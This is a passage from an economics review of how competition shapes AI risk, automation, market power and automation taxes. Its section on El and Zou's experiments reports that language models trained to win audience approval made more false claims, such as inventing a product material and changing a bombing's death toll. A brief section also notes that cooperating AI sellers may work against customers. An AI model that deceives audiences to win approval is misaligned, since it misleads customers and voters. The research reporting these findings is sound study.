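The 60% and 90% groups both faced a coordination game, but staying safe required much more trust at 60%. There, it is the better choice only for a player who thinks the rival is more than 68% likely to stay safe too, while at 90% a 3% chance is enough. Two players who always chose Unsafe at 90% could expect 6.8 points each, or about 14 pence, compared with £1.18 if both stayed safe. Participants still took risks as often at 90% as at 60%, which is hard to explain if they were working out their expected earnings.

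Real participants could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race, which makes always choosing Safe a weak strategy. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once, stay safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum risk of a setback, doing this carries only a 10% risk and yields about 99 points on average instead of 59. When the researchers added two strategies that copy the rival's previous move, one starting with Safe and one with Unsafe, always choosing Safe was not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the rival. Two players who do this stay safe throughout, because each would answer an Unsafe move with another.

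In this larger game, players should switch from almost entirely Unsafe play at 60% to almost entirely Safe play at 90%, but the participants did not. The researchers' evolutionary model fits the data best when success only weakly influences which strategies spread and players often try a strategy at random.

The experiment gives some reason to think that people match a rival's risk-taking even when it costs them most of what they could earn, but it is weak evidence about companies. The volunteers were playing for a bonus of at most £5 in a 20-minute session, while a company has far more at stake and can pay analysts to work out the payoffs. Investors, customers and regulators may also push a company to take more or less risk. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results don't show how willing people are to endanger others. Every participant had a rival, so there was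 no group developing the technology alone to show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition.

### Training AI to win customers and votes

Companies increasingly use AI to write to customers, and they can train it on what those customers respond to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories.

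For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote competing messages. Another AI model played 20 audience members with different biographies, who explained what they thought and chose one message. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning messages. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained models against the originals on 1,024 new items per task.

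After training with text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of contests in sales, 54.9% in elections and 52.4% on social media. Qwen won 50.5%, 53.0% and 57.5%. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's product description to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons.

Another AI model checked the messages for false or harmful content. The table shows how often it found such content before and after training with text feedback.

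| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouraging harmful behavior on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product listing did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

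The percentages in the paper's abstract make most of the effects sound larger than they are in absolute terms. A 14% rise in deceptive marketing means that Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27. The abstract also pairs that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the gain came from a different training method, which increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The large jump in Qwen's social media disinformation is more convincing, although Llama's fell on the same task.

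El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education and income instead of by biography. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. The rise in false claims therefore depends partly on the audience.

A seller with no rivals could train a model to please customers in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show how much rivalry adds to the problem. Rivalry does make the practice harder to stop, because if one candidate trains a model this way and gains 5 points, the opponent has a reason to do the same. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage, and voters see more disinformation. This would be a prisoner's dilemma between the candidates if the training also cost them money or damaged their credibility.

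Lying was unusually safe in this experiment because the simulated audience judged the messages without checking the facts. El and Zou note that real users may recognize false claims and penalize them. OpenAI's service blocked them from training a model on their election material, but they met no comparable restriction for sales or social media.

### Do AI agents settle on an equilibrium?

AI systems are also starting to buy, sell and negotiate for people. If they meet the same partners repeatedly, they can reward cooperation and punish defection, so a prisoner's dilemma can have a cooperative equilibrium. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, examines whether AI agents would reach that equilibrium without special training.

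Kang proves that agents come close to a Nash equilibrium over time if they learn their opponents' strategies from past play and respond increasingly well to what they have learned. The proof assumes, among other things, that the strategies each agent considers include the one its opponent is using. The result does not imply that the equilibrium will be good.

In the experiments, two copies of the model Qwen 3.5-27B played five games of at least 200 rounds each. In one condition, the model chose its moves directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off. In another, it predicted the opponent's next move before choosing its own. In the third, it inferred the opponent's overall strategy, and a planning procedure then simulated the results of different replies over many rounds.

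Around round 200, agents that predicted or planned played some equilibrium in all five games, and agents that chose directly did so in four. In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation counted as successes.

Kang then described a cooperative strategy to the agents and told them to expect their opponent to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earned 3 points a round if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. An agent that defected against a cooperator earned 5. The strategy was to cooperate, but to answer a defection with three rounds of retaliation. A defector would therefore gain 2 points once and lose at least 3 in each of the next three rounds.

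| Share of final rounds on the cooperative path | Chooses directly | Predicts next move | Plans ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents know the payoffs | 0% in every game | 0% in every game | 99.5–100% |
| Agents must learn the payoffs | 0–10% | 4–15%, but 0% in one game | 73–79% |

These agents reached an equilibrium easily, but to hold the cooperative one they needed a planning procedure, a description of the strategy and a reason to trust the other side. Two companies deploying their own agents would not automatically share any of these. The results also come from a single model playing against itself, and agents built by different developers may understand each other less well.

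Cooperation between agents can also be bad for everyone else. In one of Kang's games, two sellers cooperate by taking turns to offer discounts. This suits the sellers, but their customers might prefer the equilibrium where both discount at once.

### Do firms adopt AI because their rivals do?

Firms in the same industry often adopt a technology at about the same time. They may be copying each other, or they may all be responding to a fall in its price. To distinguish these explanations, several economists have run experiments in which they tell randomly chosen firms how many of their rivals use AI.

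Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders?*, surveyed 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. On average, firms underestimated by 14 percentage points the share of similar firms in their own country that had invested in AI. Half of the firms then learned the true figures for their own country and for Germany, France and Italy. Those firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the other firms.

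When a firm expects one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it plans to put an estimated 0.57 percentage points more of its own investment into AI. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave similar information to half of about 3,000 Italian firms. Firms that saw it became 6.7 percentage points more likely to plan to adopt robotics, but their plans for AI did not change significantly. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect on AI. Many of the firms already used AI or were still experimenting with it, which may have made them less responsive.

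Both experiments measured plans, which firms don't always carry out. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff followed German firms for a year after telling some of them about AI's productivity gains and how many firms in their industry used it. The information made firms more likely to have adopted AI a year later if the person answering the survey had a lot of say in the firm's decisions. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned about competitors' adoption, which suggests that they felt competitive pressure.

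Firms may respond to rivals because they fear falling behind, or because the rivals' choices suggest that AI works. The evidence is mixed on which reason matters more. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in less concentrated markets, as one would expect if fear of falling behind were the reason. Cullen and colleagues found somewhat larger effects in more concentrated markets, though the difference was not statistically significant.

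Why firms react to news about rivals matters for the automation models. Automating is a dominant strategy in the basic model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, but a firm in that model could still react to such news if it changed the firm's estimate of how much AI would save. If firms adopt AI mainly to keep up, their situation is closer to a coordination game. None of the three experiments tested whether a promise of restraint from rivals would slow firms down. The experiments measured investment in AI or its adoption, and a firm can do either without replacing any workers.

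### What has happened to jobs and profits?

Some companies have announced large job cuts and named AI as the reason. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. They also report that technology firms laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025, and that AI was cited as a main reason in over half of the cases. A company's explanation is weak evidence, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales or earlier overhiring.

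Broader surveys have found much smaller effects. *Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms use AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. More than two thirds used AI regularly themselves, but averaged only an hour and a half a week. An average over three years may miss a recent change.

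*The economic impact of artificial intelligence evidence from Italian firms* (2026) compares changes at firms that adopted AI with changes at other firms over the same period. Adopters became more productive and profitable. They employed more white-collar and fewer blue-collar workers, with no detectable change in total employment.

Among large American companies, the relationship between AI adoption and staff numbers depends on the industry and on how much a firm uses AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that outside the technology sector, firms with low to moderate adoption had about 2% to 6% fewer staff than those with minimal adoption, while firms with deep adoption had around 20% more. In the technology sector, greater adoption went with a larger workforce at every level. These are correlations, and large firms may adopt more AI because they can afford the upfront cost.

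Comparing the profits of firms that automate with those of other firms can't show whether automation leaves firms worse off. In the original two-firm example, a firm that automates alone gains 2 while its rival loses 5. A researcher comparing them would estimate that automation raises profit by 7, although each firm would lose 3 if both automated. The comparison misses the lost sales because they reduce both firms' profits equally. Employment figures have a similar weakness, because an adopter may keep all its staff by taking customers from a rival that then lays people off.

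These studies therefore reveal more about some parts of the automation model than others.

| Quantity in the model | What the studies add | What would measure it better |
|---|---|---|
| Saving from automating a task (s) | Italian adopters became more profitable than other firms | The cost of the same task done by a worker and by AI |
| Difficulty of fitting AI into a firm (k) | Most firms use AI but report little change, which fits either high integration costs or light use | The cost of each further task a firm automates |
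| Number of rivals (N) | Firms respond to domestic peers but not clearly to foreign ones, so the rivals that matter may be national | How a loss of sales is divided among competing firms |
| Share of income workers spend in the sector (λ) | Nothing direct | Household spending by industry |
| Share of lost pay that displaced workers recover (η) | Nothing direct | Pay records that follow people after a layoff |

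The most important missing figure is the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover. In the seven-firm example, raising it from 30% to 90% would shrink the over-automation gap from 30 percentage points to about 4. Employer surveys can't measure this share because they don't track workers after they leave. Researchers would need to follow displaced workers for several years and compare their pay with that of similar people who kept their jobs.

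Labor's share of national income is easier to track, but it can't show by itself that firms have automated too much. In the seven-firm example, worker income falls and profits rise whether firms stop at the joint optimum or continue to the equilibrium, so labor's share falls either way. It could also fall even if every displaced worker found an equally well-paid job, as long as profits grew faster than pay.

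## When does competition between AI companies help people?

In most of the models described so far, adding competitors makes the outcome worse. Economists usually expect the opposite, because a company that charges too much or makes a poor product loses customers to its rivals. They have also proved that, under certain conditions, every equilibrium of a competitive market is Pareto-optimal (the first welfare theorem).

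### What a market needs to work well

Suppose an AI translation costs a company $3 to provide and is worth $5 to a customer. If only one company sells translations and it charges $6, this customer won't buy one, and the two miss out on a combined gain of $2. A rival could charge $4, and both it and the customer would gain $1. Competition pushes the price toward $3, where everyone who values a translation at more than its cost will buy one.

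The argument that competition helps people depends on three main conditions. Each company must be too small to set the price, buyers must know what they are getting, and the sale must not affect anyone besides the buyer and seller. It is doubtful whether AI deployment meets any of these conditions.

The market for AI models has become less concentrated. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) measures concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal companies score 2,000. The score fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, though the four largest companies still had 81% of the market. A score of 2,086 is moderately concentrated by the threshold Du uses, but highly concentrated by the stricter one that US competition agencies adopted in 2023.

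The price of a million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes, also fell, from $60 with GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. This compares a leading model with a later budget one, and prices for the most advanced models did not fall steadily. Du credits most of the drop in costs to better software, but finds that prices fell faster from about May 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek entered with very low prices. In early 2025, DeepSeek offered a reasoning model at $0.55 per million tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for its own. Du concludes that OpenAI's higher price reflected market power and not cost, but this depends on DeepSeek having made money at $0.55.

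Buyers can compare prices much more easily than they can tell whether a model misleads them. Many of the people AI could harm never bought it. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

### How rivals could keep one another honest

Competition might improve AI systems' advice even if every company that makes them has an agenda. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who consults AI systems built by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug.

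Suppose two companies each sell one drug, and the two drugs are equally likely to be the right one for a given patient. The right drug is worth 10 to the patient and the wrong one 6. Each company's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 8 if the doctor prescribes its own drug and minus 8 if the doctor prescribes its rival's.

If only Company A offers an AI system, it does best by always recommending its own drug. Patients then get 8 on average, compared with 10 under honest advice, and the company gets 16. If Company B also offers a system, it can win the doctor over with advice that is slightly more honest but still favors its own drug. Company A can then do the same to win the doctor back. Each company keeps gaining by being slightly more honest than the other until both are completely honest and patients get 10.

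This works because the companies' biases cancel out. The average of their two payoffs is exactly the patient's benefit. In general, the condition is that some weighted average of the providers' payoffs *U*ᵢ, shifted by a constant *c* if necessary, is always within ε of the user's payoff *u*:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ + c − u| ≤ ε.

The weights *w*ᵢ cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If the user tries out all the providers and then picks the best one, the user's expected payoff in any equilibrium is at least

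U* − 2ε,

where *U*\* is what the user would get from a provider that shared the user's goals exactly. The same guarantee holds if the user consults every provider each time, provided that a perfectly aligned one could always make the best action clear.

The proof starts from the fact that, in an equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching to the policy that is best for the user, so that switch can't raise the weighted average of their payoffs. That average is within ε of the user's own payoff, so the user's payoff is at most 2ε below what the best policy would give.

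Advice from several biased sources is not enough if the sources ignore one another. In another of the paper's examples, a judge gets a payoff of 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The judge hears from a prosecutor's AI and a defense lawyer's AI, and two thirds of defendants are guilty. If each system acts as though it were the judge's only source, the prosecutor's always recommends conviction, while the defense lawyer's recommends acquitting every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. The judge's average payoff is then 5/3. If the two systems respond to each other, the theorem guarantees the judge the maximum payoff of 2.

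Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which a user picks one of up to six providers. In most cases, adding a second provider significantly improved the user's worst equilibrium. The simulations used small tables of payoffs, most of them made up, so they mainly confirm that the mathematics works. Their tests of the condition itself are more informative. For film ratings, the best weighted mix of 100 AI raters had a squared error about 71% lower than the best single rater's. But the raters were all versions of one model with different prompts, and real companies may differ from one another more or less than these raters did.

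The guarantee is too weak to help patients when all the providers share a bias. Suppose the doctor must choose between a drug and no drug, each right half the time, and both companies gain an extra 8 whenever the doctor prescribes the drug. Always recommending the drug gives each company 16, while honest advice would give it 14. Neither has a reason to be more honest, so patients get 8, the same as with one company. The closest mix of the companies' payoffs is 4 away from the patient's, so the theorem guarantees only 10 − 8 = 2, which is less than patients get from the wrong treatment. Adding ten more companies with the same interest would change nothing. AI companies could easily share such a bias, for example if they all earn more when people rely on AI more.

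The theorem also protects only the user. Suppose a farmer asks several AI systems which pesticide to use. One is worth 10 to the farmer but does 15 worth of harm to the neighbors, and another is worth 8 and harms nobody. If the providers' interests average out to the farmer's, competition ensures that the farmer learns that the first is the better one to use. The sellers and political candidates in El and Zou's experiment are in the farmer's position, since a system that serves them well may deceive their customers and voters.

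The model has only one user, and it assumes that this user can judge which provider serves them best and that providers can't change their systems after deployment. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) considers many users who want different things. Competition still serves them all if providers can tailor their systems to each user and a similar condition holds for each user. If providers must offer everyone the same system, as they do when they release a model for anyone to download, there can be an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful. A provider might withhold information from all its users to stop a few of them from acting on it.

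Tailoring is safe only with competition, though. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a single provider can use tailoring to exploit each person individually.

### When buyers pay for accidents

Companies that use AI often have their own reasons to want it to be safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Bad advice would hurt the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer chatbot.

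In the model, one AI provider serves several competing firms, and only those firms bear the cost of accidents. The provider can collect safety training data, which helps all of them, and each firm can collect more for itself. If the provider collects *n* units and a firm collects *k*, the firm's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β,

where *b* sets the cost of accidents and β how quickly extra data reduces them. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's data fits each firm's needs less well than the firm's own.

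A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. The table compares the safety level chosen by firms with partly interchangeable products with two alternatives. "Market welfare" means profits plus what customers gain from their purchases, excluding any accident harm that the firms don't pay for. The calculation sets β at 1 and applies when firms collect some data themselves.

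| Firms | Safety level each firm chooses (two firms = 100) | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Firms invest more in safety than would maximize their joint profit because each ignores its rivals' losses. They automate too much for much the same reason, but in the case of safety the effect helps customers. However, each firm also invests less as the number of firms grows, because it has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. With two or five firms, safety is still below the best level for market welfare.

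The provider has a weaker incentive, because it must bargain with each firm over fees and gets only part of the value it creates. If it gets half of that value, firms pay by subscription, and ρ is 0.5, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximize joint profit. The firms would be better off paying it to do more, but no firm wants to pay for a benefit that its rivals will share. The firms make up the difference themselves, so the chatbots end up equally safe, but every firm pays for work that the provider could have done once for all of them. If an industry has so many firms that they leave safety entirely to the provider, its underinvestment can make the chatbots less safe.

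Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and has only one AI provider in the main model. Tsoy also sketches a version with several providers, in which fees fall but safety investment stays the same. The model is therefore better evidence about competition among firms that use AI than among the companies that build it. Its argument also depends on the buyer paying for accidents. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing mistakes with its customers, but it has little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to attack a hospital.

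### Would one company be better?

If competition leads firms to automate too much and developers to race, a monopoly might reduce those problems, but it could also raise prices. An owner of every firm in an industry would bear all the sales lost because of its own layoffs, and a single AI developer would have no rivals to race.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, a working paper published by the International Monetary Fund, ask how an AI monopolist should set prices if it cares about the public as well as profit. Their starting point is a standard rule for monopoly pricing, which they modify to

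(P − C)/P = M/E.

*P* is the price, *C* is the cost of supplying one more unit, and *E* measures how sharply demand falls as the price rises. A company that cares only about profit sets *M* at 1. Concern for the public's total gain lowers *M*, and concern about disrupting people's jobs raises it. Concern about inequality can raise or lower *M*, depending on whether the AI competes with poorer or richer workers.

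They apply this to 525 American occupations, assuming in each case that AI can do the work at half the cost of a person. A profit-seeking monopolist would start with a markup of just over 30% on its costs and raise it to 50% as workers left the occupation and stopped competing with the AI. A company willing to give up $1 of profit to create $2 of value for the public would start with a markup of about 15% and raise it to 20%.

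An AI company that also worried about disruption would start by charging 33% for AI that replaces low-paid workers and 15% for AI that replaces high-paid ones, then move both toward 20%. A government planner with the same social concerns but no interest in profit would charge at most 7%, and that charge would eventually fall to zero.

Lehr and Restrepo conclude that an AI monopolist serves society best by not using its market power, except perhaps at the very beginning. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council for Anthropic, an AI company to which this advice might apply.

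In this model, adding a second profit-seeking company lowers prices exactly as much as making the monopolist care about the public's total gain to the degree described above. The table gives the starting point for different numbers of profit-seeking sellers. Because AI does the same work as people, workers' pay falls to the price of AI.

| AI sellers | Markup over cost | Price of AI and pay of competing workers (former pay = 100) |
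|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 66 |
| 2 | 16% | 58 |
| 5 | 6% | 53 |

Competition therefore helps people who buy what AI produces and hurts workers who compete with AI. Lehr and Restrepo find that the buyers' gains outweigh the workers' losses when there is one seller, but that protecting workers matters relatively more as competition brings prices close to cost. Their model leaves out existential risk and any fall in total demand caused by layoffs.

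Lost demand strengthens the case for a high AI price, which would discourage automation as a tax would, except that the AI seller would keep the revenue. In the earlier example of seven firms, AI costs 0.3 per task, and the firms automate 65% of their tasks when they can buy it at cost. A single AI seller would earn most by charging them about 0.63. The firms would then automate 32.5% of their tasks, close to the 35% that would maximize their joint profit if they could buy AI at cost. Workers would keep 77% of their income instead of 55%. But each firm would be 0.045 per task worse off than if nobody had automated, while the AI seller would earn 0.106 per task.

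A monopoly on building AI might also reduce the risk of catastrophe, since in models of AI races a single developer takes far more care than several competing developers do. The monopolist would still have little reason to consider harm to everyone else. Even the slower pace that Gan calculates for labs acting together accounts only for the labs' own potential losses.

A monopoly would also leave people with no other provider to turn to. In the drug example, a doctor with only one AI system gets biased advice, and the theorem doesn't help because ε is then just the provider's own bias. A monopolist could also decide what its systems refuse to discuss, whom they serve and which political views they favor. It might use this power well for years and then come under new management or government pressure. By Oberman's definition, which counts only what people can guarantee for themselves, they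 would have lost power from the start.

### Which harms grow as the number of firms rises?

Whether competition helps people depends partly on whether it is among AI developers or among the companies that use AI. An AI monopoly could reduce the number of call centers competing to replace their staff only by charging them more, and splitting up a large call center company would not affect the race to build more advanced AI.

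| Harm | Firms to count | Effect of more firms |
|---|---|---|
| High prices for AI | Companies that sell AI | Shrinks |
| Biased advice from AI systems | Companies that sell AI | Shrinks if their biases differ, otherwise stays the same |
| One company's power over the public | Companies that build or sell AI | Shrinks |
| Lower pay for workers who compete with AI | Companies that sell AI | Grows as AI gets cheaper |
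| Automation beyond what is best for firms' joint profit | Firms that use AI | Grows, mostly with the first few rivals |
| Accidents that firms using AI pay for | Firms that use AI | May grow, because each firm invests less in safety, unless the provider invests more |
| Racing and the risk of catastrophe | Companies that build the most advanced AI | Usually grows |
| Harm to people who are neither buyers nor sellers | All of them | Remains at any number, and may grow as cheaper AI spreads |

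Because these are different groups of firms, governments can decide how much competition to allow in each group separately. A limit on speed that applied to every developer could slow the race while they still competed on price and quality. But the companies that build the most advanced models also sell them, so a rule that drove some developers out of the race could leave buyers with fewer sellers and higher prices.

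## Which taxes, transfers, permits and liability rules change what firms choose?

Governments can also change what each firm pays or receives without changing the number of firms. A payment that stays the same whatever the firm does changes its profit but not its best choice. A payment changes the equilibrium only if it makes automating one more task more or less profitable. This test applies to most of the proposed remedies for over-automation, and a version of it applies to safety.

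Suppose the two firms from the first example also have outside customers, who spend 10 at each firm. Each firm then earns 10 if both keep their workers and 7 if both automate. If only one automates, it earns 12 and its rival earns 5. A basic income that adds 4 to each firm's sales raises these profits by 4, so automating still pays 2 more than keeping the worker. A 50% profit tax halves the original profits, so automating still pays 1 more. Both firms automate under either policy.

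### Payments that leave the decision alone

The same thing happens in the full model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, where a firm automates until one more task adds nothing to its profit:

s − ℓ/N − kα = 0.

Here s is the saving per task, ℓ the spending that the sector loses, N the number of firms, k the difficulty of integrating AI and α the share of tasks automated. A basic income goes to everyone, employed or not, so it adds a fixed amount to sales and does not appear in this equation. A profit tax at rate t multiplies the left side by 1 − t, so the same α still makes it zero.

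A basic income would still help people who lose their jobs. But higher sales might attract new firms, and the over-automation gap widens with the number of firms. If three firms joined the seven in the earlier example, the gap would grow from 30 to 31.5 percentage points.

The result for profit taxes holds only if firms can deduct wages and AI costs in the same way, and real tax systems treat them differently. According to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026), the effective US tax rate is 25.5% on labor and 5% on software and equipment. If those rates were added to pre-tax costs, a machine that cost 15% more than a worker before tax would be cheaper after it. The existing US tax system therefore passes the price test, but it pushes firms toward automation.

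### Why retraining, severance and profit-sharing help only partly

Retraining raises η, the share of lost pay that displaced workers recover, and so reduces the spending lost with each job. If η rose from 30% to 60% in the seven-firm example, firms would automate slightly more, because each layoff would reduce their sales by less. The gap would still shrink from 30 points to 17, because automation would do less harm.

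Severance pay makes each layoff more expensive for the firm. If firms had to pay 20% of a worker's wage for each automated task, they would automate 46% of their tasks instead of 65%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas count this as a partial remedy because, even with severance in place, firms' joint profit would be highest if they automated 25%.

A legal minimum for severance of about 0.32 per task would, however, bring firms down to the original target of 35%. Profit per task would then be only 0.005 above the no-automation level, compared with 0.016 under no policy, so owners would have reason to oppose it. Because the model has a single period, 0.32 means about a third of the worker's pay for as long as AI does the job, whereas real severance is usually a single payment. Three months' pay spread over five years comes to 0.05 a year, which would leave firms automating about 60% of tasks.

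Profit-sharing returns some of the saving to people who will spend it. But even if the seven firms gave workers all their profit, workers would spend only half of it in the sector. The effect would be the same as if owners spent half their profit there, so the gap would fall only from 0.30 to about 0.26. Firms also wouldn't share profits voluntarily, since a firm would get back about 7 cents in sales for each dollar it gave its workers.

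| Policy in the seven-firm example | Share firms automate | Share best for joint profit | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income or profit tax | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Retraining that doubles recovered pay to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Severance of 0.2 per task | 46% | 25% | 21 |
| All profit shared with workers | 61% | 35% | 26 |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

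### The tax that closes the gap

A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Each automated task takes ℓ out of the sector's sales, and the firm responsible already bears ℓ/N of that. The tax has to charge it for the rest:

τ = ℓ − ℓ/N = ℓ(1 − 1/N).

In the seven-firm example, this is 0.35 × 6/7, or 0.30 per task. A firm then stops automating at 0.7 − 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.35, the joint optimum.

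For the original two firms, the formula gives a tax of 5. Whatever its rival does, a firm used to earn 2 more by automating than by keeping the worker, and now earns 3 less. Keeping the worker is therefore the dominant strategy, so neither firm automates or pays the tax.

A tax of 3 would also work at first, but it would fail if a third firm entered, because automating would then pay about 3.7 more before tax. A tax of 5 would still work with three firms, but it would fail if the cost of AI also fell from 3 to 1, so the government would have to raise the rate as the market changed.

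The tax also needs to be higher when AI is more productive, because firms automate partly to take customers from one another. With the spending figures used earlier, the tax in the seven-firm example would rise from 0.30 to about 0.45 if AI produced 10% more per task than a worker, and to about 0.72 if it produced 30% more. Setting the tax too low would still help. The loss in joint profit grows with the square of the shortfall in the tax, so a tax half the right size would recover three quarters of the loss.

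Whether owners support the tax depends on how the government uses the revenue. At 0.30 per automated task, the tax raises 0.105 for every task in the sector. If the government keeps all of it, profit per task is 0.044 below the no-automation level, which is worse than with no policy. Returning 0.060 per task to the firms would leave owners as well off as without the tax, with 0.045 left for workers. The refund must not depend on how much each firm automates, because a firm that got its own tax back would have no reason to automate less.

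The government could instead spend the revenue on retraining. If displaced workers then recovered 60% of their lost pay, the right tax would fall to 0.17. Cash payments to displaced workers would also reduce the lost spending, but might weaken their incentive to retrain. In the earlier case where displaced workers recover 120% of their lost pay and firms automate too little, the right policy is a subsidy of about 0.09 per automated task.

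### What could a government actually measure?

A tax office can't observe which tasks a firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that it could estimate automation from compulsory reports, payroll records and purchases of AI, which rival firms have no right to inspect. These records show that a company bought AI and employs fewer people, but not that the AI caused the reduction in staff.

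Governments would therefore probably tax something easier to count. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several options, and this table shows most of them.

| What the government taxes | What it has to measure | How firms could avoid the tax |
|---|---|---|
| AI services, by token or by price | Sales reported by AI providers | Run their own models |
| Rented computing power | Sales reported by data centers | Build their own data centers |
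| Electricity and water used by data centers | Meter readings | Move the computing elsewhere |
| Profits from AI | The part of a firm's profit that AI produced | Relabel activities or shift profits abroad |
| Jobs replaced by AI | Which job losses AI caused | Leave vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing people |

The first four charges treat AI that replaces a worker the same as AI that helps one. They may also be much too small. In the seven-firm example, AI costs 0.30 per task, so a sales tax on AI would have to be 100% to match the corrective tax. A 5% sales tax would reduce automation only from 65% to 63.5%. If the cost of AI fell to 0.10, the sales tax would have to be 300%, because the harm depends on the worker's lost pay, not on the price of the software.

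Electricity taxes have the same weakness. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) mentions a proposed charge of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers and estimates that a typical chatbot query uses about 0.3 watt-hours. At those rates, the tax would come to about $16 per million queries. It might encourage more efficient data centers, but it would hardly affect a firm's decision to replace a call center with chatbots.

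A government could pay a firm 0.30 for every task a worker still does, instead of taxing each automated task by 0.30. This would change the firm's decision by exactly as much, and the government could rely on payroll, which it already measures, without having to define AI. But in the seven-firm example, the subsidy would cost 0.195 per task in the sector, whereas the tax would raise 0.105. Cutting payroll taxes would work in the same way.

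A tax in one country may also drive automated work abroad. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a border adjustment, as in carbon policy, which would charge imports for the automation used to produce them. This would be harder to apply to services than to goods like steel, because customs officers can't easily tell how much of a foreign company's customer support is automated. Faivre and Cen note that taxes on the use of AI are harder to escape by moving, because customers stay where they are.

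### What had governments adopted by late 2026?

No national tax on each automated task appears to have been in force by late 2026. The closest measures taxed something else or were still proposals. Virginia's lawmakers approved a tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use, apparently the first in the US, according to Faivre and Cen. South Korea's "robot tax" works through a tax credit for investment in automation and doesn't charge firms for each job they replace.

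US Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. This could give people a share of AI profits, but it wouldn't change the price of automating, because the amount owed wouldn't depend on how much anyone automates afterwards. A separate proposal would put an excise tax on AI tokens and spend the money on housing construction, infrastructure and care work (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Bill Gates has also called for taxes on robots and tokens, with the stated aim of deterring businesses from replacing workers (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*).

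San Mateo County in California came closer to charging businesses for displacing workers. In September 2026, its supervisors voted 4–0 for a permit system for autonomous robots, with final adoption still pending. According to TechSpot's *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs* (2026), a business that replaces a worker with a robot could move the worker to another job with at least equal pay, give 60 days' notice and severance, or pay an "Automation Impact Fee" into a retraining fund.

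These rules would raise the cost of replacing a worker, so they pass the price test. But a business can pick the cheapest option, so a high fee would have little effect if severance were cheap. The rules cover battery-powered robots but not office software. They also apply only in unincorporated areas, according to The Almanac's *San Mateo County advances rules for autonomous robots* (2026), so a business might avoid them by moving to a nearby city.

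### Why a profit tax might work better in a race

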